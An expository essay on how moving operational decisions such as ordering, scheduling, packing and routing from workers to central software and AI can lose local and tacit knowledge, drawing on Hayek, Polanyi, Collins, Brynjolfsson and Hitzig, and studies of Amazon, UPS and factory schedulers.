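# Local tacit knowledge lost when software centralizes operational decisions

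## What people on the floor know, and which decisions software took over

Warehouses, delivery fleets, shops and factories run on small daily decisions, such as how much detergent to order, who works at which station, which box to use and which street to drive first. People close to the work used to make most of them. Companies have since handed many of them to central optimizers, software that computes decisions for many workers or sites from shared data and one stated goal, such as the lowest cost per parcel. The people who used to decide had local knowledge, facts about a particular place and moment that the center lacks. They also had tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully state, such as how to judge by sight that a load will shift.

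When a decision moves from workers to software, the company sometimes loses knowledge it needed, but sometimes the wider range of information the software uses more than makes up for the loss. Companies have also started to give whole operations to AI agents, so the older evidence from warehouse floors and delivery routes is now relevant to them too. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools to do things such as place orders or send messages.

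### One order, from forecast to doorstep

At Amazon, employees called vendor managers used to decide weeks ahead which products each warehouse should stock. *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, by Alex Kantrowitz in TheWrap, describes how a manager for the Tide brand worked out how much detergent each warehouse needed and by when, negotiated the price, and placed the order. Vendor managers also talked to the brands. If a brand mentioned a coming marketing campaign, the manager could order extra for a jump in demand that the forecast did not include, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018).

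A forecasting model now does most of this work. Amazon says it covers hundreds of millions of products per day. No staff of buyers could cover that many. The model uses weather and holiday schedules as well as past sales, and it took years to develop. Ralf Herbrich, who became Amazon's director of machine learning in 2012, told Kantrowitz that textbook methods worked on perhaps 100 or 1,000 products, when the company had 20 million. His team tested many formulas by using each to simulate the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what the human staff had done.

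In a supermarket, the store manager makes the ordering decisions. A typical automated ordering system checks stock at fixed intervals and, when stock has fallen below a set point, orders enough whole cases to bring it back up. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* studied 19,417 combinations of item and store across five shops of one chain and found that managers consistently changed the system's advice by moving orders from peak days to quieter ones. One plausible reason is that a rule based on stock levels and case sizes doesn't account for how busy the stockroom is on peak days.

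The detergent also has to come from a factory. *Marrying math and mind* (Azani, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how factories usually plan production. They start with a demand forecast, then calculate a schedule of what to make and when, then a list of materials, and then a sequence of jobs for the machines. Human planners used to do more of this by hand. Unlike the software, they can still hear that a supplier is going to miss a delivery before any record changes, and they can ring up and bargain.

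A warehouse shift manager decides who works where, knowing who is fast at sorting and who came back from an injury last week. Software has also begun to influence these decisions. Amazon, for instance, built an agent that recommends where managers should move people.

Picking changed more drastically, because Amazon rearranged its warehouses instead of copying pickers' knowledge of where things are into a database. An experienced picker in an ordinary warehouse knows where to find goods. Amazon's warehouses put goods in whatever slot is free and software keeps track of them, so pickers have no stable layout to learn. Delfanti (2021), in *Machinic dispossession and augmented despotism*, studied one of these warehouses, where algorithms assign the tasks. *Fulfilling orders*, an article in a political journal that draws on Delfanti's work, adds that no worker there handles a whole order or has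 full knowledge of the inventory. In some buildings, robots carry the shelves to the picker under what Amazon calls "centralized planning software".

The next decision is which box to use. Packers used to choose it by looking at the goods and feeling their weight, and they might know that a particular brand's caps leak when the bottle lies on its side. Packing software chooses the box from recorded dimensions and weights.

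Sorting and delivery at the parcel company UPS once relied heavily on "memorization and workers' institutional knowledge", according to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) reports that the company's routing software, ORION, gives each of 55,000 US drivers an optimized route every day. ORION also keeps the routes fairly consistent from day to day, which presumably preserves some of what a driver has learned about a street. UPS announced that a later version recalculates the route during the day as traffic and pickups change.

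At an apartment complex, a driver has to find the right building, somewhere to stop and the mailroom. Drivers learned these things by going there. Amazon's mapping system, Wellspring, now infers where entrances and mailrooms are from the photos and location data of past deliveries, among other sources. Amazon says the system has matched more than 2.8 million apartment addresses to their buildings.

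### Facts that never reach the center

The best-known account of what the vendor manager and the driver have in common comes from a debate about socialism. In the 1930s and 1940s, some economists held that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody could ever give the board that information. He distinguished scientific knowledge of general rules from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing about a machine that stands partly idle, a surplus stock to draw on when supplies fail, or a steamer about to sail half empty.

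Anyone who knows such a fact could write it down, but there are a great many of them and they go out of date quickly. Hayek also argued that detail is lost when people try to send these facts upward. The center needs statistics, and producing them means lumping together items that differ in location or quality, even though the decision may depend on those differences. For example, the record shows forty cases of detergent even if six of them are behind a broken conveyor.

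Local knowledge matters because conditions change. If nothing changed, one good plan would be enough. Hayek argues that goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, with supplier B stepping in at once when supplier A fails to deliver.

In the less often quoted half of the essay, Hayek wrote that the "man on the spot" cannot decide from his own surroundings alone, because he also has to fit his decision to what everyone else is doing. In a market, prices give him the information he needs to do this. Users of tin need not know why tin has become scarce, only that it costs more. But usually no market price coordinates the work in aisle four with the work at the loading dock. A driver who knows every gate code on a street may not know that two other vans will pass it that afternoon, and central software can provide that information.

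Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, apply Hayek's argument to the firm and then argue that AI weakens it. In their formal model, local managers should keep control as long as their information cannot be transferred. AI makes it easier to codify what people know, that is, to turn it into records, rules or model weights that can be stored and copied. A shopkeeper once knew best which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream; Walmart's analysts in Bentonville, Arkansas, can now get that from sales data. This seems right about ice cream because the till records every sale, but a blocked loading bay goes unrecorded unless somebody has installed something to detect it.

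### Know-how that resists words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described knowledge that, unlike Hayek's facts, people cannot put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his slogan, "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can recognize a face among a million but cannot say how.

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi's main example is the bicycle. A rider who tips to one side has to steer into a curve on that side. For small angles, the radius of the curve must be r = v²/(gα), where v is the speed, α the tilt in radians and g the acceleration of gravity. At 5 metres per second and a tilt of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. The formula is correct but useless to somebody learning to ride, and practised cyclists follow it without having heard of it.

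Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the road while relying on, but not attending to, many small cues from his muscles and inner ear. Shifting attention to the cues can spoil the performance, as when a pianist starts thinking about his fingers.

In one experiment, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify which syllables they were. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for years and then confirmed it. So a person can learn to anticipate something reliably without being able to say what they are responding to. A company that interviews its best packer to write down the rules of packing should expect an honest but incomplete answer.

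Polanyi held that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because even a written instruction depends on a reader who knows how to apply it. Someone who has memorized a driving manual still has to learn to drive.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays out of the database

By then people were using "tacit" for things that go unsaid for quite different reasons. The sociologist Harry Collins separates them in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, and his distinctions are more useful than the slogan to anyone building or buying software.

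Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has recorded it. The person who has it may not realize that anyone else needs it. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge. He found it in the 1970s among physicists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None of them succeeded from written sources alone; every success involved personal contact with someone who had the missing knowledge. On a delivery route, examples include a gate code or the presence of a dog. A data field or a sensor can capture this knowledge if somebody thinks to add it. But Collins also counts secrets as relational tacit knowledge. If drivers keep a shortcut to themselves because it gives them a few spare minutes, they will leave the field in the app blank.

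Bodily skills, such as balancing on a bicycle or easing a pallet into a badly loaded trailer, are harder to capture. Collins calls them somatic tacit knowledge. Workers can't pass them on by answering questions. But Collins thinks science can explain such skills in principle, and engineers can sometimes get the same result in another way. A robot with fast enough reactions might ride a bicycle by following Polanyi's formula.

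The remaining kind belongs to a group, and Collins calls it collective tacit knowledge. His example is a master baker. He argues that machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Warehouse workers make many judgements of this kind, such as how dented a carton can be before it counts as damaged, or which of the orders marked urgent really are. A camera can measure a dent, but whether the dent matters depends on what these customers and colleagues would accept, which changes over time. Collins says that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that small steps from present science will not get there, though he does not claim that it is impossible.

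He has since applied the point to language models. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe how specialists in gravitational waves dismissed a well-written fringe paper, drawing largely on an understanding they had built up by talking to each other. Collins and Thorne argue that language models miss that talk because they learn from written text. A company could give a model access to such talk by recording and transcribing its shift handovers and radio traffic, though the judgement behind the words might still be hard to recover.

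The three kinds are hard to tell apart on the floor because, as Collins notes, they usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them. A packer who says "you just get a feel for it" may have a bodily skill, or may know a fact about leaking caps that nobody has asked about. So a failed attempt to write the knowledge down does not show which kind it was.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that Collins confuses knowledge with the task. If a robot learns to ride a bicycle, his scheme makes the human rider's knowledge "not quite so tacit", although nothing about the human has changed. The objection seems philosophically sound, but it matters less to a company choosing software, which mostly wants to know whether the task can be done some other way. It matters more when the company needs a person to do the task or teach it.

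### The layers of software and what passes between them

Most large operations run on several layers of software. At the top is enterprise resource planning (ERP), the company-wide system of record for orders, stock, purchasing and accounts. It often includes material requirements planning (MRP), which calculates which parts to order or make, and when, from planned output and recorded stock. For example, a plant that plans to produce 1,000 bottles needs 1,000 caps. If it has 400 in recorded stock and 200 on order, it must order 400 more, and if caps take two weeks to arrive, it must order them two weeks before it needs them. If 100 of the caps in stock are cracked and nobody has entered that, the plant will run 100 short.

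The systems that run a particular site sit below ERP. A manufacturing execution system (MES) releases, tracks and controls production orders on a factory floor. A warehouse management system (WMS) tracks stock in a warehouse and directs storing, picking and packing. The controllers that drive conveyors and machines sit below these systems, and the sensors and motors are at the bottom.

The industrial standard ISA-95 sorts these systems into numbered levels, and the OPC Foundation's summary, *ISA-95*, gives the time scale of each. Machine controllers respond in fractions of a second, MES and WMS work on a scale of days down to seconds, and ERP works on a scale of months down to days. "Real time" means a few seconds after something happens on the floor for the systems that run the site, but for ERP it can mean once a day or a few hours after the shift ends.

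Systems in this stack send plans down and get reports back. The ERP system sends the production schedule to the MES, as ProcessOnline's *Integrating your ERP and MES to improve operations* describes, and the MES sends back a report of what the floor has made. In the warehouse, the customer's order for detergent goes down to the WMS, which assigns a picker and a shelf. When the picker scans the bottle, the stock figure drops by one, and the change goes up to the systems that plan the next purchase.

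Systems can share only the information they have fields for. ISA-95 covers information about materials, equipment, physical assets and personnel. In the OPC Foundation's *Why ISA-95?*, the personnel information is mostly about identity, training and permission. For example, a WMS can hold a driver's fork truck certificate. That record is useful and may be legally required, but it leaves out much of what the shift manager knows about the same driver. A central optimizer such as ORION or Amazon's forecasting model can use far richer data, but it too can only work with what some system has captured.

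### Advice, defaults and enforcement

People may still have the final say on a decision that software computes. The software may only recommend an action, so nothing happens until a person acts. It may set a default, which takes effect unless a person changes it. Or the company may choose hard enforcement, where the software's decision takes effect and local staff can change it only within narrow limits or not at all.

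Amazon's purchasing moved most of the way along this scale within a few years. Forecasts first appeared in the vendor managers' tools as an aid. In 2015, Amazon introduced a program called "Hands off the Wheel", under which the software's orders went through by default. Senior managers set high targets for the share of actions that employees should leave untouched. Staff could still intervene but had to justify it, according to the Los Angeles Times, and TheWrap's excerpt adds that some changes needed approval from a category manager, a very senior employee. For certain brief sales, suppliers eventually dealt with a web portal that determined whether Amazon would accept the offer and how much it would buy.

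People can therefore keep the formal right to change a default while using that right becomes steadily harder. That is not necessarily a mistake. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Kantrowitz that buyers lost freedom and flexibility in ordering, but she told the Los Angeles Times that the software was "a better model." Neither account gives figures comparing the buyers' errors with the software's. Research on planning software has paid little attention to the human role. Azani and colleagues found 59,404 articles on production planning, of which 856 discussed it.

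People who disagree with the software can get a different result through an override or a workaround. In an override, a person openly replaces the software's decision with another, using a right the system grants. A workaround is an unplanned way of getting work done despite the system, often by entering data that is not literally true.

A store manager sees an automatic order for 40 cases of detergent but wants 60, because the shop across the road has just closed. If the system allows it, she changes the order to 60. The order history shows both numbers, so somebody can check later which was right. If the system doesn't allow it, she can record 20 of the cases on her shelf as damaged, and the software will order 20 more. She still gets 60 cases, but the stock record is now wrong by 20 and doesn't show that she disagreed with the forecast.

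## When it pays to move decisions to the center

Suppose the store manager is right that her shop needs 60 cases of detergent because the shop across the road has closed. Her company can let her set the order, or it can get the news to the central ordering system. In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992), the economists Jensen and Meckling treat much of a firm's design as this kind of choice. People decide better when they have the relevant knowledge, so a firm can pass the knowledge to whoever has the right to decide, or give that right to someone who already knows. The better choice depends on how much each would cost the firm.

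Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so buying a physics book doesn't by itself transfer the knowledge in it. Absorbing knowledge also takes time, and some opportunities are gone by the time the recipient has done so.

Even facts that look easy to send can take a lot of work to send. After a mistake, it is often obvious that one phone call would have prevented it, but nobody knew beforehand which fact would matter. To be safe, the store manager would have had to report the closed shop along with the roadworks, the school holidays and hundreds of other things, most of which headquarters would never use. Jensen and Meckling argue that the relevant cost is that of sending all of it.

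Moving a decision to local managers can also cause losses, because they have interests of their own. A manager might order too much if customers complain to her about empty shelves while another department pays for the waste. Economists call the losses from such conflicts and the cost of controlling them agency costs. As a decision moves down the hierarchy toward the people who know most about it, losses from poor information fall and agency costs rise. The best level is the one where moving the decision further down would raise agency costs by as much as it reduced losses from poor information.

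Even a firm that makes a decision at the best level will sometimes get a bad central order or a self-serving local one, so one such mistake is weak evidence that the decision is being made at the wrong level. The best level is sometimes near the top. A machine operator knows the quirks of a machine, but the chief financial officer probably knows more about how much the company can borrow.

### Two managers and a headquarters

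Companies also centralize because decisions at different sites affect each other. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig start their model from this point. If ten sites coordinate directly, each has to deal with nine others, which makes 90 one-way links. With a headquarters in the middle, ten links are enough.

The model has two local managers and a headquarters, such as the managers of two cafés and the head office of their chain. Each can put in effort that no contract can specify, for example by learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Afterwards they divide the proceeds, and each one's share depends on how much they add to the groups they could work in. People who expect a small share put in little effort. Ownership matters because the owner of a café can withhold it from the others, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask which ownership arrangement would lead to the most valuable effort overall.

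Whether centralizing decisions is worthwhile depends on two numbers, the coordination gain (λ) and local autonomy (α). The coordination gain is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. It is at least 1, and a λ of 1.5 means that the same effort yields 50% more. Local autonomy is the yield a manager could get from her own café without headquarters, divided by the yield she and headquarters could get from it together. It ranges from 0 to 1.

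Call that joint yield v. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager's reward for extra effort includes λv/6. If she owns her café, it includes v/6 + αv/2 instead. The fractions come from the rule for dividing the proceeds, and the rest of her reward is the same in both cases. She therefore has more reason to make an effort under central ownership when

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés. So when the condition holds, central ownership gives everyone more reason to make an effort, and the total surplus is higher. For a manager with α = 0.3, λ has to exceed 1.9. If she could achieve nothing alone, any coordination gain would be enough.

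The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With α = 0.3 and λ = 1.5, central ownership gives the manager less reason to make an effort and headquarters more, and headquarters' effort may matter enough to make central ownership the better choice. A λ below the threshold therefore doesn't show that the managers should keep their cafés.

The formula is more useful for explaining what pushes control toward the center, and what can stop it, than for judging a particular company's decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for any real company. Their model is also about ownership and bargaining, and all three parties end up working together whoever owns the cafés. A warehouse shift manager never owned the warehouse, and her employer can't use the formula to find out whether its software draws up better rosters than she does.

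Central ownership can lose its advantage when knowledge stays in the manager's head. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that a café produces nothing without its own local knowledge. If that knowledge can't be transferred, headquarters and the first manager can't produce anything at the second café without its manager, even if headquarters owns both cafés. The coordination gain therefore drops out of the comparison between central and local ownership. Headquarters has the same incentive under either arrangement, but each manager has a stronger one if she owns her café. Local ownership is then better however large λ is, which is roughly Hayek's conclusion.

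Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then suppose that AI lets headquarters hold local knowledge. The café and the knowledge about it can now move together, so the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. A chain can therefore go from a clear case for local control to a clear case for central control with no change in λ, because its knowledge has become transferable.

### How much headquarters can process

Headquarters may have all the information and still be unable to use it in time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N similar managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their sites. The sufficient condition for central control becomes

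λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten sites and α = 0.3, the bracketed term is about 1.37. If headquarters can process only five sites, N/K is 2 and λ must exceed about 2.73. If it can process all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.37. With two sites, both of which headquarters can process, the formula reduces to 1 + 3α.

The figure of 2.73 depends heavily on the model's assumption that a site headquarters owns but can't process contributes nothing when headquarters works with that site's manager. In practice, neglected sites usually keep running, though not well. If they kept the value they have without coordination, the same reasoning would give a threshold of 1 + (N/K) × α(N + 1)/(N − 1), which is about 1.73 for five sites out of ten. More processing capacity would still favor the center, but by much less.

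Software such as Amazon's forecasting model clearly raises K, but a larger K doesn't mean that the center has the right information about each product.

### Cookies and satellites

Companies were moving decisions to headquarters long before today's AI. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that used forecasts of customer traffic to direct its shops. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, it prescribed when to mix dough and bake, which varieties to promote, whether to call in extra staff, and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level."

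From 1987, Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite, so that managers at headquarters could see the sales of each product as they happened. By 1991, its Retail Link system generated replenishment orders for each store and shared sales data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters decided which items each store would stock and in what quantities.

Both companies show that central control of shops could work with the technology of the time, at least for products that a till or a traffic count can track. Neither case includes a comparison with similar shops that kept making their own decisions. Walmart also had enormous buying power, so we can't infer from its success how much central ordering contributed.

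Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest US retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40% today, and that firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger. This evidence fits their theory, but it is indirect, because a chain's size doesn't determine how much freedom its store managers have.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also grant that several things favor local control. People on the spot may be better at tasks that depend on touch or on reading a face. Rare situations leave little data to learn from. Signals take time to travel, and a rover on Mars has to act on its own because a message from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to reach it. Laws may require a human to decide, or customers may want one. They expect most of these limits to matter less as AI improves.

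That is plausible for skills and for learning from few examples, but less convincing for local facts. A more capable model can make better use of a single report about a leaking cap, but it has no information about a leak that nobody has reported.

### When headquarters has the tacit knowledge

Information technology can also carry knowledge from the center to local staff, and may then give them more authority. Jensen and Meckling compare Mrs. Fields with the department store chain J.C. Penney, which used satellite television in the 1980s to let its buyers in New York show goods to store managers around the country. The store managers, who knew local tastes, could then choose their own stock. Jensen and Meckling conclude that information technology has no general tendency to centralize decisions, because the effect depends on whose knowledge becomes easier to move.

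In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economist Goldfarb argues that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, among the people who understand marketing and supply chains. The franchise manual often already covers the local work. If AI makes tacit knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner may gain more than headquarters does. She could forecast demand and manage stock with tools that only a large company could once afford, and might no longer need the franchise.

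Goldfarb also points out that coordination doesn't require central control of every decision. Online marketplaces handle payments and logistics for huge numbers of small sellers, who still decide what to sell. His argument depends on wide access to AI, which he thinks is likely because earlier computing technologies spread quickly and became cheap.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig partly anticipated the objection. They accept that their logic can also favor local decisions when knowledge from headquarters becomes transferable, but they expect the center to keep its advantage where sites depend heavily on each other. A delivery network seems to be one such case. A driver with a good route planner on her phone still doesn't know which parcels the other vans are carrying, unless the company shares that too.

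Goldfarb's argument is strongest for people, such as restaurant owners, who can leave and take their business with them. Employees such as warehouse pickers can't do that, so better tools give them more control only if the company also gives them the right to decide.

### What happened inside firms

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, tested whether different technologies push decisions in different directions. They reason that an employee who meets a problem can either learn the solution or refer the problem to a superior. Technology that makes information easier to look up should move decisions down, because employees can solve more problems themselves. A nurse with good diagnostic tools, for example, can treat patients who once needed a doctor. Technology that makes communication easier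 should move decisions up, because employees will refer more problems to superiors, as when an ambassador with a telephone gets instructions from home.

The evidence covers about 950 manufacturing plants in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The interviewers didn't know how well the firms were doing, and the managers didn't know that anyone was scoring their answers. Bloom and colleagues combined the scores with separate data on the software each firm used.

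ERP, the company-wide system of record, was associated with more autonomy for plant managers, by about 0.19 of a standard deviation, while an intranet, a private network linking the company's sites, was associated with less, by about the same amount. The ERP result contradicts the simple expectation that putting the whole company's data in one place reduces plant managers' power.

Such correlations could arise because firms that already trusted their plant managers bought different software. Bloom and colleagues therefore used two outside influences on what firms bought. One was distance from Walldorf, Germany, where the leading ERP supplier, SAP, is based, since closer firms were more likely to have ERP. The other was the national price of leased data lines, which affects the cost of an intranet. The results were in the same direction, although Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that both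 influences predicted firms' choices less strongly than they would have liked.

The effects are modest. Bloom and colleagues estimate that increasing the share of firms with ERP by 20 percentage points would raise plant managers' autonomy by 0.038 of a standard deviation, which most plant managers would probably not notice. The researchers consider this substantial because it matches the effect of a 38% increase in the share of graduates in the workforce.

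It also matters whose autonomy Bloom and colleagues measured. A plant manager who can now approve a new machine may use the same ERP system to take the production schedule away from a shift supervisor. The researchers did ask about workers' control over their pace and tasks, which was greater in plants with computer-aided design and manufacturing software. Its link with intranets was negative but not statistically significant. They didn't ask who chose the box or the route. The study also doesn't show whether any of these shifts were beneficial, because it records where decisions were made but not how good they were.

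The best evidence on performance comes from the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. There are respectable arguments for both centralizing and decentralizing in a crisis, since headquarters can push through closures that local managers would resist, while local managers can see sooner what their customers have stopped buying. In June 2009 the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, published advice to decentralize, and in December it published advice to centralize.

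Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) found in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* that firms whose plant managers had more power before the recession did better in the industries it hit hardest. Among 1,330 firms in ten countries, those in industries where exports fell saw sales shrink by 8.2% a year if they were decentralized and by about 11.8% if they were centralized. In the other industries there was practically no difference. In a separate dataset of about 8,800 US plants, the gap was very similar, at 3.5 percentage points.

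The gap did not exist before the crisis, and it closed after roughly five years. By 2012, centralized US plants in the worst-hit industries were recovering faster than decentralized ones. Aghion and colleagues stress that decentralization is the wrong choice in many environments.

They explain the pattern with a small model. A plant manager prefers some action, which may or may not be the most profitable one. Write c for the chance that it is, k for the company's loss when it isn't, P for the chance that headquarters can tell from early results what the manager has done, and C for the cost of finding out. The gain from central control is then

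P(1 − c)k − C.

A crisis can raise k, which favors the center, because the manager may resist layoffs that the company needs. But a crisis also makes results noisier, so headquarters finds it harder to tell a bad decision from bad luck. P then falls, and central control becomes less useful.

To see which effect was stronger, Aghion and colleagues measured turbulence by how many products US plants added or dropped between censuses. Decentralized plants did relatively better where this turnover had risen most. When the analysis included both turnover and the fall in exports, the effect of turnover remained, while the effect of exports shrank by a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. This supports the idea that rapid change makes local information more valuable.

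Firms had chosen their own structure, so decentralized ones may have differed in other ways that helped them. Aghion and colleagues compared plants within the same firm, controlled for many other characteristics and looked for the same pattern before the crisis, and their conclusion held. The result is fairly persuasive for decisions about investment, hiring, products and marketing. Its implications for the order quantities and routes that software now sets are less clear, because the centralized firms of 2008 relied largely on managers at headquarters. A forecasting system fed by live sales might have detected the drop in demand before they did, or it might have kept extrapolating from the boom.

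### Knowledge that arrives incomplete or out of date

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument for centralizing decisions depends on a manager being able to hand over her knowledge completely. In their model, the knowledge either stays with her or moves to headquarters, and the two cases have opposite results. Most real transfers are partial. Walmart's headquarters learns what each store sells, for example, but a till doesn't record customers who leave because a shelf is empty.

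A partial transfer of local knowledge is still useful, because a shop with a slightly wrong range of ice cream still makes sales. The assumption that a site needs all of its local knowledge is therefore too strict if taken literally, since it would make a partial transfer worthless. In a simple extension of the two-café model, headquarters achieves only a share s of the extra yield from coordination, λ − 1, because part of the knowledge is missing. The sufficient condition then becomes λ > 1 + 3α/s. With α = 0.3, the threshold is 1.9 if s is 1, 2.8 if s is a half, and 4.6 if s is a quarter. As s approaches zero, no coordination gain is large enough, which agrees with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's result for knowledge that can't move at all.

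A company can't find s by counting the facts it has captured. It might record 95% of what the packers know about its products and still miss that one brand's caps leak. Jensen and Meckling's point about not knowing in advance which fact will matter applies here too. The easiest facts to collect are the ones that come up every day, and the missing ones may be those that would have changed the decision.

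The model also doesn't account for knowledge going out of date, because the parties settle who owns what, make their efforts, and collect the proceeds only once. Suppose each fact about a site has a 5% chance of becoming false in any given week, and s falls in line with the share of facts that are still true. After ten weeks without an update, about 60% of the facts are still true, and the threshold for λ has risen from 1.9 to 2.5. After half a year it is about 4.4. In practice the loss could be worse, because a false record can do more damage than a missing one. Software that has no entry for a loading bay may leave the choice to the driver, but it will send a truck to a locked gate if an entry wrongly shows the bay as open.

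How much this matters depends on how the center gets its updates. Sales figures stay current because the till updates them with every sale, which helps explain why ordering moved to headquarters so early. The center usually learns of a site's temporary problems only when somebody reports them. The size of a detergent bottle may stay the same for years, so a packing program can rely on last month's measurement. But a conveyor can break at nine and be running again by eleven, and a planning system that gets its figures at the end of the shift won't show that six cases were out of reach in the meantime.

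## What the central plan leaves out

A central optimizer can calculate correctly and still give a bad instruction. Its model may have no field for the fact that matters, or the field may contain a wrong number. It may plan as if every worker were average. It may also react to a change that will be over before anyone has finished acting on it. These faults need different repairs, some much easier than others.

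### Facts with no field

Factory scheduling is a good place to look for facts missing from central plans, because researchers have spent decades comparing the mathematics with what schedulers do. An open job shop is a factory that takes varied orders and sends each one through its own series of machines, so somebody has to decide which job each machine does next. Textbooks treat this as the problem of finding the best order, for example the one that makes the fewest jobs late, given the jobs, machines, processing times and due dates.

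In *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory*, McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott (1988) compared this puzzle with real scheduling in a preliminary field study. They concluded that the theory applies only where conditions are basically static and the shop behaves like the model. A preliminary study can't establish how many shops are like that. But McKay later spent long periods in factories, and his later papers describe what the schedulers there took into account.

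McKay and Black (2006), in *Aversion Dynamics*, list what a scheduling algorithm typically contains: quantities, processing times, release and due dates, the order of operations, setup times, the machines each job needs, and penalties for finishing early or late. Some models add random breakdowns but usually treat them as independent of the work the machine has just done. This is reasonable for a breakdown caused by a lightning strike, but less convincing for a machine that has just finished five dirty jobs in a row.

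McKay studied one scheduler, whom he calls Ralph, for six months. Suppose a large order is due on the last day of the month, the job takes two days, and the factory hasn't made the part for half a year. Ordinary scheduling software would probably start the job two days before the deadline. Ralph reasoned that a lot could have changed since the factory last made the part, so he would start early enough to get new material and try again if something went wrong, or run a small batch first as a test.

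Whether he was right depends on the chance of a fault. Suppose a fault would delay the job by five days, and a day of lateness costs the company 20 times as much as a day of storing finished parts. Starting five days early costs five days' storage if all goes well and saves five days' lateness if it doesn't. If p is the chance of a fault, the early start pays when

20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21,

which is just under 5%. If 2% of all jobs run into such a fault, software that applies this average will wait. But if the figure is 15% for parts that nobody has made for six months, waiting is a mistake, even though the software calculated correctly from the number it had.

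In this case the missing fact was probably in the company's own records, since most factories record what they make and when, but the model didn't use it. McKay and Black responded by writing scheduling rules that become more cautious after this kind of warning sign and then gradually return to normal. So some of what Ralph knew could go into software once somebody noticed he was using it.

Other facts are harder to include. McKay and Wiers (2006), in the *Handbook of Production Scheduling*, list ten unstated assumptions common in scheduling models, including that Mondays are like other days, that the work doesn't affect the machine, and that the company's goals stay the same throughout the schedule. In a case study, McKay analyzed the information that people needed when such assumptions failed. Much of it could in principle go into a program, but about 30% was not easy, or not legal, to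 computerize.

In that study, a crew's attitude during training determined one job's place in the schedule, but it mattered only for that job, on that day's shift. An analyst could have added a field for attitude afterwards, but hardly anyone would have thought to do so beforehand, which is the difficulty Jensen and Meckling described.

The 30% figure comes from a single case study and is a share of the extra information, so it doesn't mean 30% of a computed schedule would be wrong. Software has also become much better at using notes written in ordinary language. A scheduler could now type a sentence about the crew, and a program might make sensible use of it, but the scheduler would still have to realize it was worth typing.

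About 10% of Ralph's daily decisions concerned future risks, and McKay and Black report that he built the rest of the plan around those decisions. A program that matched him on the other 90% could therefore still produce a very different schedule.

Schedulers also change the facts they are working with. MacCarthy (2006), in *Organizational, Systems and Human Issues in Production Planning, Scheduling and Control*, describes field research in several industries in which schedulers spent little time drawing up schedules. A computer system had usually done that already. Instead, they checked whether materials and people would be available, dealt with shortages, and used their contacts to get urgent work through. An algorithm that takes a shortage as given may find the best schedule around it, even when a scheduler could have resolved the shortage with a phone call.

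Even so, people are not reliably better than software at scheduling. McKay and Black also saw schedulers who worked mechanically from due dates and processing times, much as software would. Some were too new to know better. Others had managers who ordered them to follow fixed rules, or had stopped trying because nobody followed their schedules. McKay and Wiers report that schedulers at one factory began each day by deleting the computer's plan and starting again by hand. The plan may have been useless, or deleting it may have been a habit.

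Some factories can follow a computed plan almost unchanged. McKay and Wiers give process plants, automated work cells and mechanically controlled assembly lines as examples. Conditions there are predictable enough that the standard fields cover most of what matters.

### Stock that isn't there

A data field is useful only if the number in it is correct. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate. Differences between stores accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the errors, and differences between product categories accounted for 26.4%. Most of the variation was therefore among products of the same category in the same store. Stock audits were associated with smaller errors, and complicated store environments with larger ones.

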